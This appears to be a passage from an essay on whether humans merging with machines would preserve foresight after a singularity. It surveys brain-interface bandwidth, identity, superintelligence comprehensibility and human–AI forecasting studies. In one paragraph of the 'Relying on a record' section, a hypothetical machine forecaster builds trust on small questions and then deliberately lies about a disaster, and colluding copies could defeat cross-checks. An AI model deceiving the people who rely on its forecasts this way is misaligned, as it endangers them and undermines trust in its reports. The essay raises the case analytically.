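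An upload could also copy itself and average the copies' forecasts, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 forecasters make equally large errors that are unrelated to one another, averaging cuts the typical error by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they easily might among copies of one mind, averaging cuts the typical error by only about 10%. Merging with different minds would bring more variety in the mistakes. Kurzweil expected machines to pool their memories and intelligence, with a million of them becoming one and then separating again.

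In the posts that Hanson selected from the debate, Sullivan gave a reason not to expect too much from direct links of this kind. Individual people misuse words, contradict themselves and speak faster than they think, even though the parts of each person's brain already have direct neural connections to each other. Connecting several brains might give them more to reason with but leave them just as prone to error.

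### How fast a brain can communicate

Most people picture brain interfaces when they hear the word "merge". In 1993 Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. He thought that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers placed an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a link without using up one of the brain's existing paths would be harder still. He suggested that the connections might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animals.

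The rates researchers have measured in people are much lower. In 2025 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man whose ALS had taken away his intelligible speech. He had used an implant at home for nearly two years to turn his attempts to speak into text, at an average of about 56 words a minute. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues, also in 2025, described a system that gave a synthetic voice to a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. It produced about 47 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and about 91 when she chose from a set of 50 phrases. People speak at around 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation.

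Words per minute can be a misleading measure, because a predictable word carries less information than a surprising one. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 56 words a minute, at five letters a word, is about 4.7 bits per second. That is a twentieth of what Vinge had hoped for stroke victims. A choice among 50 phrases carries at most 5.6 bits. If each phrase has five words, the faster speech, at 91 words a minute, conveys less information, about 1.7 bits per second.

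Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the brain may be the bottleneck. They collected estimates of how quickly people express information in tasks such as typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and found that the estimates cluster around 10 bits per second. An expert typist typing 120 words a minute produces ten letters a second, which carry about 10 bits. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggested that Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, could use a telephone instead of his implant, because they predicted that he would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

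Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out much of what the nervous system does to control the body, most of it without conscious thought. Someone who walks across rough ground while talking constantly makes small corrections that a typing test doesn't measure. The 10 bits count only the choices that matter to the task, so the figure also depends on which differences in behaviour the researcher treats as meaningful. It measures what people express and may be a poor guide to how much they consider beforehand.

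An implant may be able to read more than a person can deliberately express. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from a device in sheep. It played sounds to the sheep and decoded those sounds from their brain activity, so the figure measures the device's capacity rather than the animals' ability to communicate.

None of these rates limits how well a merged person could predict. A probability stated to the nearest percentage point takes fewer than seven bits, so a link of 10 bits per second could deliver more than one forecast every second. Sending the model of the world that justifies those forecasts could take much longer. If the model were 10 gigabytes, it would take about 250 years at 10 bits per second. At the million bits per second that Vinge imagined for the optic nerve, it would take 22 hours, assuming the brain could interpret it.

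A slow link could therefore give people excellent predictions that they didn't understand. Those would be useful, but they would do little to answer Vinge's weak claim, which is about understanding. The trials also mostly read signals out of the brain, whereas a merger would have to put knowledge into it. Existing implants can produce flashes of light or a feeling of touch, which is far from adding a belief, let alone the reasons for it.

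### When the machine does the forecasting

Kurzweil expected that by the end of this century, the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. If that happened, it's hard to see what the biological part would contribute to a forecast.

One way to find out whether a merged person's foresight comes from the machine part would be to disconnect it and test each part alone. Suppose the merged person has a skill of 0.60 on some set of questions, the machine part alone also has 0.60, and the biological part alone has 0.20. The merger has raised the person's skill from 0.20 to 0.60, so in one sense the person now has more foresight, but the machine would have predicted just as well without the person. If the pair scored 0.70, the biological part would be adding something, and it would be more natural to credit the foresight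 to both.

A defender of merger can reply that people already rely on parts of themselves that they don't control or understand. Nobody consciously works out how far away a cup is, yet we say that the person sees the cup, not that their visual cortex sees it for them. A machine part that had developed alongside someone, shared their memories and served their aims might belong to them in the same way. This reply is reasonable for that kind of machine, but much weaker for a rented service that a company could alter or switch off, which would be more like an adviser.

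Altman's 2017 description of the merger so far is not encouraging. He wrote that phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. If the merger continues in that direction, the combined system may predict the person extremely well without improving the person's own foresight.

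He still thought a merger was probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* takes up his idea and argues that people may need to merge with machines faster to keep their collective grasp on the world. These are reasons to want a merger, but they don't show that one would preserve human foresight.

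### Whether the person who asked would still be there

Vinge objected to "horizon" mainly because it assumes the same person is looking throughout. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo developing into a child. The change is so large that it seems wrong to say the embryo's horizon has widened, even though one could say that the child is an enhanced embryo and contains everything the embryo was. His second reason came from computing. In distributed systems, processes start, stop and move between machines all the time. If some had human-level minds or better, he expected "weird things" to happen to the idea of a lasting self.

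Vinge had raised the problem in 1993 when discussing immortality. He thought that a mind which stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would come to resemble a tape loop. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had grown enough.

The comparison with an embryo goes too far in one respect, because memory could connect an enhanced person to her earlier self, while a child has no memory of being an embryo. An embryo has no questions about the future for the child to inherit, but a woman who wonders in 2026 whether her grandchildren will live on Mars could remember the question after any number of enhancements and recognise the answer.

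Chislenko accepted more of the problem and drew a different lesson. He wrote that change beyond recognition, even for the better, looks much like destruction, and he called this "death forward". His solution was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of oneself as a process. The philosopher Derek Parfit had defended a related view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, which comes in degrees.

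Small steps can still add up to a very large change. If someone keeps 90% of their memories and character through each year of enhancement, no single year will feel like dying, and they will have good reason each year to identify with who they were the year before. But after 50 years, only about half a percent of their original memories and character will remain. Thinking of oneself as a process makes this easier to accept, but the person making forecasts in the fiftieth year will have very little in common with the one who began the enhancements.

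Whether a merged forecaster is still the same person matters to the claim that people would keep their foresight, though not to whether there will be good forecasters after a singularity. People who hope to keep their foresight by merging therefore face a trade-off. Modest changes, such as running one's existing mind faster, would leave little doubt about who was forecasting, but they would improve foresight the least. Changes big enough to let someone follow a strongly superhuman mind would make it doubtful whether the same person was still there.

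### Seeing ahead later and seeing ahead now

Suppose that merging with machines works as well as Kurzweil hopes and raises no problem of identity. In 2059 an augmented woman forecasts the events of 2060 and is nearly always right. In 2026, before she was augmented, she tried to forecast the same events and could only guess. Her later forecasts can't improve those guesses, because she didn't have them in 2026.

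Someone who expects to know more later doesn't yet know what she will learn. Suppose that in 2026 she thinks her later self is equally likely to give some event a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. Her best estimate in 2026 is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though she expects to be almost certain later. This holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. If she expected her later self to lean towards yes on average, she should already lean that way.

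Kurzweil's claim that merged people will adapt is therefore compatible with Vinge's claim about what people can know beforehand. A completely successful merger wouldn't refute even the strong unpredictability claim. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, compares Kurzweil's singularity to an event horizon, which always appears further down to someone falling in.

A gradual merger might work as a relay. A forecaster in 2026 could predict events up to 2030, a slightly augmented forecaster in 2030 could predict events up to 2034, and so on. Someone would always be able to predict the next few years and correct the course, which is an advantage over a sudden change, although the first forecaster still couldn't see past 2030.

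The prospect of better foresight gives people a reason today to put off decisions that can wait. Suppose someone must choose between a good policy and a bad one, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now gives a 50% chance of picking the good one. Waiting for a later self who can tell them apart 95% of the time raises that chance to 95%, provided the delay does no harm and the later self still wants the same things.

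People have to make some decisions without the help of a better forecaster. They have to settle the goals of the first superintelligence before it exists, and anyone considering merging with a machine has to decide with the mind they have now.

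## What a person without augmentation could still foresee

Some people will never merge with machines, because they refuse to, can't afford it or die too soon. How much foresight they lose will depend on whether they need to understand the stronger minds around them, predict them or only rely on them. A patient who doesn't know how a drug works and can't predict its effect on her can still do well by trusting a doctor with a good record. Similarly, an unaugmented person might not understand a superintelligence but still predict some of its behaviour, or might do neither and still be able to rely on its forecasts.

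### Whether people could understand a stronger mind

Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this puts all creatures on a single scale, where none can understand anything much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Our ancestors acquired general language, perhaps because they had to keep track of who had said what about whom in large tribes. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and much more restricted ones, and in Hanson's view people already belong to the first group.

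How well one mind can grasp the general nature of another then depends mainly on how much it knows about minds. Hanson allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers in only a few years of serious work. He also didn't expect any single person to grasp everything, since groups already understand things that none of their members do.

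Sullivan went further and proposed that all undamaged human beings and other thinking creatures can comprehend the same things. He based this on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given the right instructions and enough memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. People can follow instructions with pencil and paper, so they can do the same. Sullivan compared a superhuman mind to a new computer chip and ours to an old, slow one. A difference in kind would be more like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. He had seen nothing to suggest that such a gap separates us from a superhuman mind, though he acknowledged that he might never know if he was wrong.

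This argument depends on having enough time and memory. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total, for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation a second, eight hours a day, for 50 years would complete about half a billion. Calculating a single word by hand would therefore take about 30 working lives, and the last worker still wouldn't know why the model produced that word.

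Working memory is another obstacle, because people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. They can write the rest down, but they still have to see how the parts fit together, and some truths may have no short explanation. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Most people can understand that statement, but the proof took up 200 terabytes, and someone reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to read it.

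Sullivan accepted that some ideas could be too big for our memories, but he considered this a difference of degree. For someone who wants to understand an idea before they die, a large enough difference of degree is as bad as a difference of kind. His argument helps Hanson's case by removing one reason to think some ideas would stay incomprehensible however long we studied them. It doesn't show how much of what stronger minds know could be explained briefly enough for a person to use.

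Vinge didn't claim that superhuman minds would escape every limit Sullivan had in mind. He didn't expect them to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers, although such things no longer seemed starkly impossible to him. His intuition was still that Hanson was wrong, but Hanson's fog is compatible even with minds that are very hard to follow.

Vinge attached a 1996 essay to his reply, in which he described the post-human world using two familiar things, bacteria and companies. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split, and what a failed company learned often survives it. Vinge imagined minds that would do both. His description may be wrong, but a reader can follow it, and this is the kind of general understanding Hanson meant.

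### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess allows a small test of Hanson's view, because machines have been better at it than people for decades. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although nobody had built those concepts in. A stronger mind that works on the same problem as people may therefore share many of their ideas. It is harder to tell whether people can learn the ideas they don't share.

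Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas and teach them. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior lines it had considered. They kept one of these candidate concepts only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

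Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster had three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before studying the solutions and four after.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
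| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, even though the detour looks like a waste of time. A grandmaster called the concept behind this puzzle useful but "not natural".

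These results give Hanson some support, since people seem to have picked up ideas that a stronger player developed without their help. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept because the sample was small. They had also selected concepts that could be taught to another program, and the students were among the best players alive. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles.

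The 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, since a candidate could be unsuitable because it was already familiar or applied to only one position.

Hanson expected people to learn new concepts through explanation, but the grandmasters learned from examples. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions of the concepts may not capture them fully. If stronger minds can teach us mainly by example, we will need many examples, and there may be few for events that happen only once.

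### Predicting without understanding

AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer in these puzzles, so the scores also measure how often the grandmasters predicted a stronger player's move. Prediction can work with far less understanding than the grandmasters had. On 7 September 1998, Finney discussed the argument that posthumans would be as far above us as we are above insects. Insects probably understand nothing, but he argued that evolution has instead given them a model of the world, which guides a butterfly to flowers and away from predators.

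Finney thought this model worked reasonably well on people, at the level of detail it is meant to capture. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some people who approach a butterfly do want to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time. He concluded that we might be able to predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour even if we come nowhere near appreciating posthuman thoughts.

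An insect's model can still miss the human actions that most affect the insect. A butterfly can escape a child with a net, but it cannot anticipate that a farmer will plough up its meadow. Many insects may also die before a population's model improves. After manufacturers began putting glucose in poisoned cockroach bait in the 1980s, some cockroach populations evolved to avoid glucose only because the cockroaches that liked it died. People can learn from observation instead, provided that a superintelligence behaves consistently for long enough and its first surprise does not kill them.

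Finney's point about detail also applies to AI systems. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a person can seldom predict from an explanation exactly which summary of a news story a model will write. The explanation might still narrow the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an event's opening ceremony, and that may be all the person needs to know.

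Researchers test this kind of foresight by showing a predictor how a model answered one question and asking how the model will answer another. Suppose a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A predictor that relies on this explanation will expect the model to say that starfish swim too, and will be misled if it says they don't. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it, and comparing the two shows whether the explanation helped.

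Explanations can make an AI easier to predict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models became better at predicting every model tested once they saw its explanations of itself. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes. With explanations that good, a predictor that got 70 answers in 100 right by itself would get about 80 right. Very weak models tended to explain themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models did not reliably do better. Superintelligences therefore may not explain themselves better just because they are more capable.

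*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less benefit from models' explanations when it looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8, tried to predict the behaviour of Qwen3-8B and a related 397-billion-parameter model. The original models' explanations didn't help. After further training, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

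The weak predictors presumably made so many mistakes already that even a faulty explanation could improve their guesses. Similarly, a superintelligence's explanations might help an unaugmented person on balance, but the person would have trouble noticing the wrong ones. The gap in ability would also be much larger than in these experiments, and the person would usually want to predict the course of events, not just a model's next answer.

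Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. They could still study its past behaviour, as sailors did with the tides.

### Relying on a record

Anyone who records a machine's forecasts and what happened afterwards can calculate its Brier score without knowing how the machine works. But they need enough questions to tell which of two machines forecasts better. Suppose one machine picks the right one of two equally likely answers 90% of the time and another 80%. Over 20 questions, the better machine will lead by two correct answers on average, and luck could easily hide the difference. Over 400 questions, it will lead by 40 on average, which is about four times the typical random variation.

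Vinge expected the largest and most complex computer systems to come to resemble living things. He thought people would accept some of the unpredictability of animals in these systems, even where lives were at stake, and pointed out that people had already relied on animals this way. A dog handler cannot smell what a search dog smells, but can test the dog by hiding volunteers under rubble and counting how many it finds.

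People can accept some claims without a track record. A program can check every step of the 200-terabyte proof, so they only have to trust that program and the computer that runs it. But nobody can check a forecast this way before the event, and a good record can be a poor guide to the next forecast for several reasons.

A person who judges a machine by its forecasting record has to wait for the results. They could collect 400 results within a year if the questions take a month to settle, but would wait 20 years for the first result on events 20 years away. Someone who can't wait that long has to assume that a machine with a good short-range record will also forecast well at long range. That assumption may be wrong, because a machine that is excellent at predicting next month's food prices could be hopeless at predicting whether people will still buy food in 20 years. A large number of results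 can also mislead if the questions all depend on the same thing. For example, 400 questions about one election may mostly test a single judgement.

A trusted forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If a machine publishes a probability p, worried customers withdraw their money and raise the chance of failure to 0.05 + 0.9p. A forecast of 5% would therefore be too low, because publishing it raises the true chance to 9.5%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5.

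Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can publish an accurate prediction even though voters react to it, as long as their reaction changes smoothly with the predicted number. But the machine's accurate forecast would have made the bank ten times as likely to fail. There may also be more than one accurate forecast: if customers ignore a low number but panic at a high one, either number could turn out to be right. Whichever forecast the machine published would then determine how likely the bank was to fail, and the machine's score would not show this.

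A forecaster could earn people's trust on small questions and then lie about a large one. Suppose a machine gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on 999 yes-or-no questions. On the thousandth, it deliberately gives a disaster a probability of 0.01, and the disaster happens. Its mean Brier score, a measure of forecast error, rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. A person could reduce this risk by giving more weight to important questions and comparing forecasters with different owners. The comparison would offer much less protection if the forecasters were copies of one another or all gained from the same lie.

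Finally, a machine's good record may come from conditions that no longer hold. Credit-rating agencies had rated company and government bonds for decades before banks asked them to rate complicated bundles of home loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also had a reason to rate generously, because the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings.

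Counting only recent forecasts would help when conditions change, but it leaves fewer results to judge by. If conditions change every month and it takes a year to collect 400 results, most of the record will always be out of date.

### Whether the gap would stay small

All this matters less if augmented people don't get far ahead of everyone else. In his 1998 comment, Sandberg asked whether technology spreads fast enough to prevent such a gap. If new technology builds on old technology faster than knowledge of it spreads, the leading groups will pull further ahead.

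Sandberg found some reasons for optimism. In the 1980s almost all Swedes with mobile phones were rich, but by 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one. Figures for several other technologies suggested that adoption was getting faster. People who sell information still have it afterwards, and advanced groups benefit from having more capable customers and partners. But those who already have valuable information may trade it mostly with one another. Sandberg also expected the ability to use computers well to matter more as access to them spread.

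Even if new abilities spread faster than before, the gap between the leaders and everyone else may widen if progress speeds up too. Suppose the leaders' abilities double every two years and everyone else reaches the leaders' present level four years later. The leaders will always be four times as capable. If the doubling time falls to six months and the delay stays at four years, they will be 256 times as capable. The delay would have to fall to one year to bring the ratio back to four.

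Sandberg thought that amplifying intelligence would greatly speed up growth but could also greatly speed up the spread of technology, and he did not claim to know which effect would be stronger. He doubted that any one invention would give its first owner almost unlimited power over everyone else, since the owner would have to detect and stop every rival. The United States had failed to do this with nuclear weapons. Vinge replied that new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that even people with large investments in the old kind would have to adopt it. But he also thought that something like a third world might appear inside rich countries, perhaps varying from one city block to the next, and that this would cause acute social strains.

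Even if augmentation spreads quickly, people who don't want it will face the same gap, though there will be fewer of them. They would gain more from the spread of forecasts, which are easy to copy. Weather services already publish theirs for everyone. But a good forecast of next week's share prices is worth most to an owner who keeps it secret, so unaugmented people may get superhuman warnings about storms long before they get them about markets.

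## How well people and AI systems forecast together

Nobody has joined a person to a machine closely enough to test whether merging preserves human foresight. The nearest evidence comes from people who forecast with an AI system. How much people can contribute depends on how well the AI forecasts alone, and AI forecasting improved a lot in 2026.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the test uses two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. "Dataset" questions are written by software from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher on a later date. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 50 is as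 good as an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

In spring 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on ForecastBench's market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had an interest in reporting a human lead. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

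Across both kinds of question, the institute could not distinguish Cassi's accuracy from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions from today's systems, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them. It plans to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

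Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions. In early 2026 it held a tournament for 173 AI systems, or bots. A team of ten expert forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one, did the same for a team of leading bots, and scored the teams against each other. It had made the same comparison in four earlier quarters.

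| Period | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. At −20, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros, and at −1.3, about 1% less. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, so combining the bots' forecasts was part of why they nearly matched the Pros.

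Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup in which humans and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won the summer cup, the first AI to win one, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner.

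Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the rankings don't show how close the scores were. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The best AI forecasters are probably now about level with the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus allows no human involvement in its bot tournament, so the results don't show whether a person could have improved the bots' forecasts.

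### Better than the person, worse than the machine

An AI system can improve a person's forecasts without the person improving the AI's. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to compare the pair's forecasts with those of the person alone and with those of whichever of them is more accurate alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares human-AI pairs with people alone and with the better of the two partners working alone. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner by 0.23.

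The pair beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the machine, but did worse than the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision and could therefore override a good answer from the machine.

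Most of these experiments did not test forecasting, and they used AI systems that are now old. But their results are discouraging for ordinary forecasters. AI systems now forecast better than almost everyone except the best humans, so most people who work with one are less accurate than the system, as were the people who read the hotel reviews.

Early experiments mostly tested whether AI helped people forecast. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six questions and an assistant that ran on a language model. The assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group, whose weaker model gave no specific forecasts. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events usually happen) helped. This is good evidence that people forecast better with AI, but it doesn't show that people add anything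 to what the AI could do alone.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot that included that comparison. Teams of three forecast ten questions each from the prediction market Polymarket, some with a language model and some without. Everyone entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the people who had used AI by how they worked with it.

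| Forecaster | Number | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 0.055 |
| The market | | 0.035 |

The 42 people who used AI scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than the people without it and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check their own guesses scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 every time. Ming thinks they used the model to confirm what they already believed.

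The nine people Ming calls Cyborgs, who reasoned back and forth with the AI, are the most encouraging case for merger. They beat the best models, which scored 0.046. They tended to explore what might upset the expected outcome and leave the data analysis to the model. Among the people who used AI, those who were better at taking other people's perspectives made smaller errors, while scores on reasoning tests made little difference.

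Nine people is a very small sample, though, and teammates answered the same questions, so their scores were not independent. Ming also sorted people into groups only after seeing how they had worked. In a larger study, Ming plans to control more strictly when people forecast relative to the market. Timing matters because someone who forecasts a few days after a competitor may simply have seen more news. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's.

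### How much weight a weaker forecaster deserves

Suppose that instead of leaving the person to decide how much to trust the machine, someone takes a weighted average of their separate forecasts. J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger studied how to choose the weights in 1969. Assume that neither forecaster is biased, that the machine's errors have a standard deviation of a and the human's of h, and that the correlation between their errors is r. The weight on the human forecast that makes the variance of the error as small as possible is

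w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

and the smallest variance is

a²h²(1 − r²) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

When the machine is more accurate than the human, the human's forecast should get a positive weight only if r, the correlation between their errors, is less than a/h, the ratio of the machine's typical error to the human's. A less accurate forecaster is therefore useful only if its errors differ enough from those of the more accurate one.

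For example, take a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.2. The best weight for the human forecast is 0.14, which reduces the variance of the error from 1 to about 0.91. Equal weights would raise it to 1.45. In this example, the human forecast helps only if its weight is below about 0.29. People who give their own opinion more weight than that will make a good machine forecast worse, which may partly explain the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

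If the machine then improves until a = 0.2, the best weight for a human whose errors are uncorrelated with the machine's is only 0.01, which reduces the variance by about 1%. If the correlation is still 0.2, it now exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the best weight is slightly negative, and the best forecast is the machine's shifted slightly away from the human's.

The same mathematics applies when the machine is the less accurate forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, gave four language models 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, reduced the error by 3.35%. The gain was similar in size on 1,173 later questions,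 but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

The models' forecasts deserved more weight when fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. Their combined weight averaged about 0.20 on the questions with the least participation and about 0.03 on those with the most. This suggests that large crowds had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts. When the models were shown the existing forecast before making their own, they could improve it only about half as much.

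Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that humans and language models tend to make similar mistakes. When both forecast the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between their errors was 0.22, and combining their forecasts reduced the error of the adjusted human forecasts by less than 3%. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian made its own forecasts worse, but the combination then reduced the error by 6.5% because the correlation had fallen to −0.34.

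They also proved that a person who is unsure how good the machine is has less room to benefit. If the person's and the machine's errors are negatively correlated, the person can be certain of improving just by knowing that the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be certain of improving only when the machine is informative enough, and their own forecast noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, and only one made the correlation negative.

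The reported correlation on ForecastBench questions is 0.96. This is hard to interpret because the human forecasts used had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what always answering 0.5 would give.

Events that even the best possible forecaster couldn't predict can also produce a high correlation without any shared misjudgement, because they make humans and machines wrong together. If such events add 4 to both variances in the first example, the correlation rises from 0.2 to about 0.7. The best weight for the human forecast is still 0.14, because averaging can't remove error that affects both forecasts equally. Including the human forecast now reduces the total error by less than 2%, so measured gains may look small even when a person corrects a useful part of the avoidable error.

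Luck also limits how far machines can outperform people at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. Such small gains might mean that good forecasters are already close to the limit, though other subjects may leave more room because sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable. The essay gives about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than the best human forecasters. If that happens, the weight given to human judgment in joint forecasts will shrink towards zero.

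### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Human-computer teams have a longer history in chess, where Vinge proposed in 1993 that they be allowed to enter tournaments. In León in 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

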